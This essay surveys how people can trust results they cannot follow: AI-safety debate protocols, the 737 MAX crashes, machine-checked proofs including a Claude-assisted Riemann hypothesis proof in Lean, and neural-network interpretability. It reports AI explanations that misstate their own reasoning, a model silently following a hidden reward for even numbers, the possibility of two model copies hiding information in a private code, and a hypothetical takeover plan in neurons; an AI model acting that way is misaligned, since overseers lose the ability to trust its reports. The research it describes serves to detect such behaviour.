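Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Mathematicians know that it isn't prime, because it fails tests that every prime passes, but nobody knows its factors. In a slightly tidied version, a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none between X and its square root. If both claims were true, the number would be prime, so at least one is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly choosing a new X to narrow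 the range.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge checks a few steps at random, the flawed argument and the correct one will usually both pass. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one error, checking 20 steps at random finds the error 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a test for primes. The physics arguments worried them more, because the dishonest ones looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, they write, a debater repeatedly picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected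 enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

Experts are vulnerable to this because they often believe things for reasons they can't turn into an argument for a layperson. A physicist with long experience of similar problems may see at once that an answer is wrong but not know which of 1,000 elementary steps contains the mistake.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing who has to find the flaw. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that smaller claim until the debate reaches a question a person can judge. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

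For RSA-2048, suppose the factor is equally likely to be above or below X. The estimator gives each of the prover's claims a probability of 50%. One of these figures is too high and the other too low, but the prover doesn't know which, so on average it gains nothing by challenging either. The estimator therefore only has to be about as uncertain as the prover, and no longer has to find the factor.

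Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can win too, but only if it can find a way of splitting up the claim that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change whether the main claim is true. Without stability, the method rejects sound arguments along with unsound ones. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's own authors found and fixed.)

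Stability is a demanding condition. Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99.9% certain, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. If each is 99.99% certain, the chance is about 90%. People can't reliably tell those two levels of certainty apart, so their judgements about the steps give them little reason to trust the whole argument. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence is more robust, because its conclusion can still hold if a few of them are wrong.

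The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the final small questions correctly and that training leads both systems to good strategies. It doesn't show how often real questions can be split up in a stable way. Many long mathematical proofs seem unlikely to split up this way, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. For those, it is safer to check every step, which a proof assistant can do if somebody first writes the proof in a language it can read.

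## Systems and proofs that no single person understands

If a proof assistant has checked every step of a proof, people can be confident that the proof is correct even if nobody has read it through. Long before proof assistants existed, engineers also built things that none of them understood completely. An airliner has hundreds of thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers, and the engineer who knows why a turbine blade won't crack may not know how the radio works.

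### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Engineers write a specification for each part, setting out what it must do and under what conditions. Specialists test the part against its specification, and auditors check the test records. Other engineers can then use the part by reading the specification. For example, a programmer can rely on a sensor to measure an angle to within half a degree without knowing what is inside it.

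Confidence in the whole aircraft comes from an inference with three premises:

1. Every part meets its specification whenever the conditions stated there hold.
2. Those conditions do hold once the parts are together in one aircraft with a crew.
3. An aircraft whose parts all meet their specifications is safe.

Testing parts one at a time supports only the first premise. The other two depend on how the parts affect each other, and a system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs to consider.

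The last two premises failed in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

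On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the same false reading set off other warnings, and the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The sensor on the Lion Air flight was faulty, but an airliner should survive one faulty sensor, and MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots reacted when the tail moved by itself. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this movement, or the other warnings that failure would set off. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the documents Boeing submitted for certification did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

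This explanation isn't hard to follow. According to the US House committee that investigated the crashes, a Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A what-if question like that can expose a false premise, but only if someone who knows about the software, the sensor and the pilots has to answer it.

### Processes that nobody can go through

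Investigators could reconstruct the crashes step by step. Nobody can do that for a weather forecast, which takes trillions of arithmetic operations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every step that bears on whether its result is right. An airliner's design is opaque to each engineer, though a large enough team could go through all of it together. A forecast is opaque to any team. Meteorologists trust it because they know the equations behind it and can compare past forecasts with the weather that followed.

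Proofs seemed free of this problem until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to check that each arrangement can be replaced by a smaller one to give a map that still needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest.

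People can follow this outline, but they can't go through the computer's part. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning short and clear enough for one person to go through completely. He didn't doubt the theorem, but he argued that mathematicians who accept it are relying on a computer having worked properly, which they know only from experience, as physicists know that their instruments work. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveyability helps people check a proof but isn't part of what makes it a proof.

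People can also miss errors in the parts of a proof they can survey. The best-known error in Appel and Haken's argument, which they later corrected, was in the part that people had checked by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had a proof assistant check the whole argument, including that part.

A proof written by people without computers can also be too long for any one person to survey. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof that the known list of these groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages by roughly a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was finished. But one large case depended on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with more than 1,200 pages. As with the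 737 MAX, experts had vouched for the whole before an essential part had been checked.

On 26 October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff wrote it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The theorem had therefore been safe to rely on, even though no one person could have vouched for it from having read the proof.

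### A proof of 17 million lines

In these cases, mathematicians understood the main ideas before a machine checked the details. With the Riemann hypothesis, the machine's check came first.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number. For a trillion, the estimate is only about 38,000 higher than the true count of 37,607,912,018. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s), whose values at complex numbers *s* encode where the primes are. He conjectured that all the zeros of this function have real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

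On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), they had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof that a person could read.

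Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. He warned that his own account of those parts, which drew on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

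So the person who announced the proof could not fully explain it. In the past, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. But the next day, volunteers and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria that the proof met:

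1. **The formal statement is correct.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
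4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the raw file, including Lean's own and others written independently in different programming languages.

Lean's checker is a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Like any program, it can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that kernels written in different languages are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement is stronger evidence that a proof is correct than repeated runs of one kernel.

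All these checkers use Lean's logic, though, so a flaw in the logic could make them all accept a false proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if the standard axioms of set theory are sound. The checkers also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom result rules out the kind of placeholder that made an attempted translation of the unit distance disproof worthless. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results rest on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with help from Claude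 Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. But the results came from the kernels, and he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

### What people still had to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write something complicated, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can also redefine ordinary symbols so that a theorem looks like a famous one but means something else. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

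Mathlib's statement is short. In words, it is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(s) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Someone who knows the subject can test this with what-if questions. Without the exception for −2, −4 and −6, the statement would be false. If a mistake in the definition of ζ had left the function with no zeros at all, the statement would be trivially true and a proof of it worthless. Even "½" needs care, because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 1/2 can mean 0. (Here it means a half, because the real part of *s* isn't a whole number in Lean's sense.)

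The definition of ζ had passed a demanding test before Alpöge used it. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe developing the theory of the zeta function and its relatives in Mathlib. They used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem that a sequence that goes up in equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ..., contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. Faulty definitions would probably have made that proof impossible. It also helps that the statement was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

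People evaluated one sentence and its definitions themselves. Programs checked the 17 million lines, and people judged those programs. Evaluating the sentence and its definitions required knowledge of Lean and number theory, but far less than following the proof would require.

### From a checked proof to a readable one

Alpöge's statement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. He explained on 23 November that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but many news reports repeated the figure as fact, and MeteoWeb was still doing so in December. The 17 million lines of Lean code do exist, though Alpöge says in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it might turn out to be unnecessary.

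He was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Six kernels accepted the compact version. Someone checking one line a minute for eight hours every day would need 97 years for the original and a little over five months for the compact version. In five days the proof had gone from far too long to survey to just about surveyable, so the length of a first machine-written proof is poor evidence that people will never understand the result.

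Readers who go through every line still need an outline to follow the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that use it. The estimate limits the size of certain weighted sums over the primes throughout very long stretches of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, those sums would exceed the limit somewhere. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so ruling them out on one side rules them out on the other.

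Lean has also checked the later steps separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. A specialist in one half of the proof can therefore rely on the other half without understanding it, much as a programmer relies on a sensor's specification. But the mathematical specification is complete, because the later steps use only what the estimate states. Boeing's safety analysis, by contrast, depended on an assumption about pilots that turned out to be wrong.

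The estimate is much harder to explain. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a draft written with three AI systems, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that relied heavily on AI. No independent person had fully reviewed either by the start of December. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note that presents the central mechanism without the computational detail.

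These accounts also have to be evaluated, because the kernels checked only the Lean code. An AI-written English account of a correct proof can still contain false statements or describe a different argument. Readers can compare an account with the code line by line, and Naskręcki's atlas links its steps to the code to allow this, but they must be able to read both Lean and the mathematics.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

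In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They think proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. In practice, mathematicians trust each other about areas outside their own, but in principle each could check the proofs. A proof that people can't understand doesn't give them this kind of reason, because they have to trust a machine and the people who ran it.

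This objection resembles Tymoczko's but concerns understanding more than length, so it is easier to reconcile with the classification of finite simple groups, where different experts understood different parts and could explain them to others. Its implications for the Riemann proof are less clear. If people come to understand that proof next year, they will presumably say that it was a proof all along.

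The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct without claiming that anyone understood it. At the end of their statement, which IT之家 (2026) reprints in full, they say they look forward to work that will help explain the new ideas. The communities agree with De Toffoli and Duede about nearly all the facts, and differ mainly over whether something that establishes a theorem without explaining it should be called a proof.

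In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and then someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally the field absorbs it into its textbooks, often with a better proof than the first one. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later ones.

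By early December, the Riemann proof had passed the first two stages and was partway through the third. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, is waiting for the fourth. Business Standard reports that the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Tao nevertheless thinks that a result shouldn't be published if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification. Alpöge, by his own account, could not yet have given that talk. But if he had waited until he could, nobody outside Anthropic could have started to check or explain the proof. Tao's rule makes more sense for journals, where referees' time is scarce, than for posting code that machines can check.

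He also warns that explanations can be too polished. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the writer struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. AI-written proofs tend to cover trivial points at length and new ideas only briefly. Smoother prose could make this worse by making the hard and easy steps look equally simple.

Understanding a proof used to be useful partly for catching mistakes. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they check the details. A proof with a clear strategy is also more likely to survive a small error, because someone can usually repair the faulty step. A machine-checked proof doesn't need this protection. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude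 took 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a community effort to do the same, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The 13 million lines of code didn't add to experts' existing understanding of why the theorem is true.

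People also want to understand proofs so that they can reuse the ideas. Someone who only knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true can already do a lot with it. Many theorems in number theory, and some in computing, depend on a generalised version of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved a large part of that version, so many of those theorems no longer need the assumption. AI systems also seem able to help extend a method before most mathematicians have understood it. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions, and people must again check that the formal statements are the right ones. The Lean proof assumes three published theorems, and Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that the assumptions match what was published.

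### How AI-written proofs differ from human ones

An AI-written proof may be hard to understand because the mathematics is difficult or because the writing is poor. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure the quality of the writing.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with Mathlib, which is written mostly by people. When a proof needs the same piece of reasoning five times, its author can prove that piece once and refer back to it. OpenAI's proofs avoided 31% of the repetition that could be avoided this way, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Among proofs that don't use Lean's automatic tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. OpenAI's proofs also contained more intermediate claims that served no purpose. Removing all such claims and proving everything directly would have shortened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared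 with 13% of Mathlib's.

These figures measure repetition, not how hard a proof is to understand. But both habits probably make a proof harder to follow, because a reader has to recognise repeated reasoning each time it appears and work out whether each intermediate claim matters. Safal Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs were longer mainly because they used more automation. Apart from the automation, they were no more compressible than Mathlib's.

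Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, a geometry textbook about 2,300 years old. For each proposition, the models could use only Euclid's definitions and axioms and the propositions before it. Li and colleagues then compared which of these each proof cited. On average, two AI proofs of the same proposition shared about 68% of the citations that appeared in either one. The average overlap between an AI proof and Euclid's was about 37%.

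The AI models also relied more on first principles. About 40% of their citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. People who know geometry well normally use an established theorem instead of rebuilding it, so they may find it harder to see the main idea in a proof that starts again from the definitions.

The ideas differed less than one would expect from these numbers. About 68% of one model's proofs took the same route as Euclid's, in either more or less detail, and about 27% took a different route. The models also had instructions to list everything they used, while Euclid often left the obvious unstated. Because Euclid was the only human author, the study can't show how much two human authors would have differed.

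Both studies leave room for optimism about readability, because someone can remove repetition, unused claims and excessive detail from a correct proof while a kernel confirms that it remains correct. Sernau's team did this with the Riemann proof. Neither study tested whether people understand a proof better after such editing.

### Where correctness can be checked without understanding

Mathematicians could accept 17 million unread lines because each step in a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker can verify a step without knowing what it is for, and if every step is valid, the whole proof is valid. The same inference from parts to whole failed for the 737 MAX. It works for proofs because a theorem's conditions are part of its statement, and no one can apply the theorem in Lean until someone has proved that those conditions hold. A proof's validity also doesn't depend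 on anything outside the text, such as a working sensor.

Mathematicians also agree on the rules, even when they dislike the result. Klowden and Tao give the example of Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. When others found a subtle flaw in his argument, he acknowledged the error and withdrew the claim.

Software is the closest parallel, because what a program does follows from its code by fixed rules. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI system translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and then proved the new version correct for every possible input, whereas tests can try only some. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires just that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, a program that leaves every file unchanged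 would satisfy it. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also cover file size, just as somebody had to read Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

Chip makers have used similar methods for decades to prove that processors do arithmetic correctly, particularly since Intel had to replace faulty Pentium chips in the 1990s. A machine could also check calculations this way in large parts of physics and engineering. It could confirm that a set of equations predicts a certain load on a bridge, but not that the equations describe the bridge. A proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented either crash, because the specification was unsafe.

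Most explanations people need differ from mathematical proofs. A diagnosis or an account of why a company failed has no agreed list of permitted steps, and its correctness depends on facts outside the text.

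## Explanations of what happens inside a neural network

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI system may want to know why it is right and what made the system give it. The first question is about the patient, and the doctor can look at the X-ray for evidence such as a shadow. The second is about the system, which may have responded to the shadow or to a mark in the corner of the image showing which ward the patient came from. The diagnosis can be right in either case, and medical knowledge won't tell the doctor which feature the system responded to.

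People often only need to know why an answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what a formula does, and an account of how the model produced it might only confuse them. But a hospital that wants to use the diagnostic system on other wards needs to know whether the system relies on the mark.

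### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful* explanation describes what produced a system's behaviour, while a *plausible* one only has to sound right. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, and found a case where the two differ. One set of calculations estimated the size of the answer, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Inc. Russia reported the mismatch as a sign that the model isn't aware of its own strategies.

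The school method is a good explanation of why 95 is right, but it isn't how Claude got the answer. A reader who checks every step will find nothing wrong. As with the drawer lock, someone has to look inside to find the fault.

### A model's account of itself

Sarkar argues that people should not expect a language model to explain its own answers faithfully. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and it produces explanations the same way. A faithful explanation would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity that led to the answer, which the model may be unable to do. Sarkar calls such explanations *exoplanations*, because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and thinks they deserve no more trust than any other output.

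One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

The argument depends on that "if". A language model explaining its answer can reread the words and also draw on numbers it computed internally while processing them, so some information about how the answer arose is available in principle. Experiments are needed to show whether models use it.

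In 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. They could sometimes name the concept, even though nothing in the text they had read revealed it. Sarkar's conclusion is therefore too strong as a claim about what is possible. But even the best model named the concept only about a fifth of the time, and doing so is much easier than giving a full account of one's reasons.

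Other evidence supports his caution. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. When its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even one, such as 42. Without that line, it always gave an odd one. It never mentioned the reward, so someone who saw only the request and the reply would not have known why the answer was wrong.

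Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because a model that can't solve a problem without intermediate steps has to use the ones it writes. That advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

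### Comparing an AI's explanation with one's own

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people, because they have to interpret it. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed people images and asked them to predict which of two categories, such as toaster or quill, an AI system would choose for each. Some participants saw only the image, while others also saw a map of the parts that had influenced the system.

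People without a map expected the system to agree with them, so they predicted its choices badly when it was wrong. The maps improved predictions, especially in those cases. So explanations helped, but the way they helped matters. Yang and colleagues propose that people compare the system's map with the one they themselves would have drawn for each category. In their model,

probability of a category, given the map ∝ probability before seeing the map × exp(−λ(1 − *s*)),

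where *s* is the similarity between the system's map and the person's own map for that category, and λ sets how quickly a poor match counts against it.

In an example with invented numbers, a person looks at an image and thinks there is an 80% chance the system will choose "toaster" and a 20% chance it will choose "quill". The system's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions the person would outline for a toaster and 0.8 to those for a quill. If λ is 3, the map raises the odds of "quill" by a factor of about 6, and the person's estimate for "quill" rises from 20% to 60%. Yang and colleagues found that a model of this kind predicted people's responses better than one without this comparison.

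The comparison works if the system uses roughly the evidence a person would use. Suppose instead that it chooses "quill" because of a watermark in the corner. Nobody would outline the watermark for either category, so the similarity is about zero for both and the estimate stays at 20%. The map is faithful, but it doesn't help the person predict what the system will choose.

A map of the parts of an image that a system relies on can be more misleading when it highlights the parts a person would use. If it highlights the feather of a quill, people will probably assume that the system recognises the shape, as they do. If the system actually responds to the fine texture, it may fail on a line drawing of a quill, and people could not have predicted this from the map.

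### Predicting what a neuron will do

People can test an explanation of a network without judging whether it sounds right. One test is whether someone who has only the explanation can predict what the network does with new inputs. Another is whether changing the part of the network that the explanation names changes the behaviour as the explanation implies. Both tests are what-if questions, like the one about the uncut key, but a computer can run them thousands of times.

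Researchers have automated the prediction test for individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network. As a language model reads, each neuron produces a number for each word, called its *activation*. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata used AI to explain neurons in three steps:

1. A language model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
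2. Another model reads the description and some different passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
3. A program scores how well the predictions match the real activations, for instance by their correlation.

The table shows how this might go for one neuron and two rival descriptions. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from "citrus fruit" | Prediction from "sour food" |
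|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| grapefruit | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| vinegar | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation "citrus fruit" gets a correlation of 0.70, and "sour food" gets 0.99. Someone who had seen the neuron respond only to lemons and grapefruit would have found "citrus fruit" convincing. The neuron's response to vinegar lowers that explanation's score, which reveals the mistake even if no person notices it.

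Even with a score of 0.99, the neuron might also respond strongly to a phrase that occurs once in a million passages. A test on a few thousand passages would almost certainly miss this, so the score would not change. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a real neuron for Colorado that has a rare secondary role involving tornadoes. Rare cases matter because one reason for studying networks this way, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), was to anticipate problems before they appear in use.

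The score also covers only what makes the neuron active, not how the rest of the network responds. A neuron that responds to sour food could help the model write recipes or have almost no effect on its output. Descriptions of neurons can score well even in a network with random, untrained connections, because those neurons still respond differently to different words. Researchers therefore need to compare their scores with those from an untrained network before treating a good score as evidence that the network has learned something.

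### Whether most neurons are understandable

Almost no neurons had good explanations by the standards of the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The usual theory was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

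Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Nobody would have predicted that from "cats and cars", so the new description is tidier and also does better on the prediction test.

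*I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, quotes Cammarata's estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The review warns that the 90% figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1.7%. The closest comparison is Cammarata's newer estimate for GPT-2 XL, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, though this may be an easier standard than the one he used in 2023.

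Much depends on how strictly a "single meaning" is defined. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. If descriptions can be that elaborate, a patient researcher could probably find one that fits almost any handful of examples. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning.

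People can check a description of a neuron by using it to make predictions about new text. In November, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published tests of whether a description allows someone to pick out the passages that activate a neuron, predict how strongly they activate it, and write new passages that should activate it. Writing new passages is a demanding test, because a vague description gives little idea of what to write. They conclude that neurons can be described concisely and predicted.

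Nanda's other objection would apply even if every description were accurate, because danger can come from how the parts work together, as it did with the 737 MAX. Hindustan Times gives his example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless alone but forms part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

The number of parts involved also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, in 23 models, how many neurons were needed on each word to keep the predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. So a person may be able to understand any neuron they choose but still be unable to go through all the neurons behind a single word. Cammarata replies that understanding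 compounds, as in a crossword, where each answer narrows down the others. That is plausible, but many people and programs would then hold the explanation of the whole network jointly.

### Changing the part that the explanation names

A description can predict a neuron's activity perfectly even if the neuron has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore test what a neuron does by changing its activity and seeing how the model's output changes.

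In a 2025 experiment, Claude was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and ended the next line with "rabbit". Researchers at Anthropic thought that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the line. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how they tested this by removing the concept "rabbit" from the model's internal activity, or adding another such as "green", which changed how the line ended. If the explanation had been wrong and the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, a change made before the line began should have had much less effect.

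When a change to a model's representations has the predicted effect, the cause may be simpler than the explanation being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and the new ending appeared about half the time. They point out that the change might only have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Their odd-number experiment avoids this problem. They changed the model's representation of the reward for even numbers into a penalty, without adding anything about odd numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of similar size had less effect. This is good evidence that the reward was part of the cause, although the model's own reply had not mentioned it.

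### Turning activity into text

To make these changes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They begin with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the better the score:

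score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average activations).

Both errors are average squared distances. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not measure whether the text is true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that, say, stored information in the order of the sentences. To check for this, the researchers reordered the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

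The texts still often get details wrong. In the rhyme experiment, one contained the claim that the model had been reading about someone "wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the model's input. Training improved the texts in other ways, but such false claims appeared about as often as before. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several words were more likely to be true.

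If an explanation mentions a jacket that was not in the text the model read, anyone can catch the error by checking that text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the same kind of mistake could affect claims about the model's reasoning, where it is harder to detect. People want to know what the model was "thinking", but they cannot look that up, and the tool that writes the explanations is itself a language model, good at producing plausible text.

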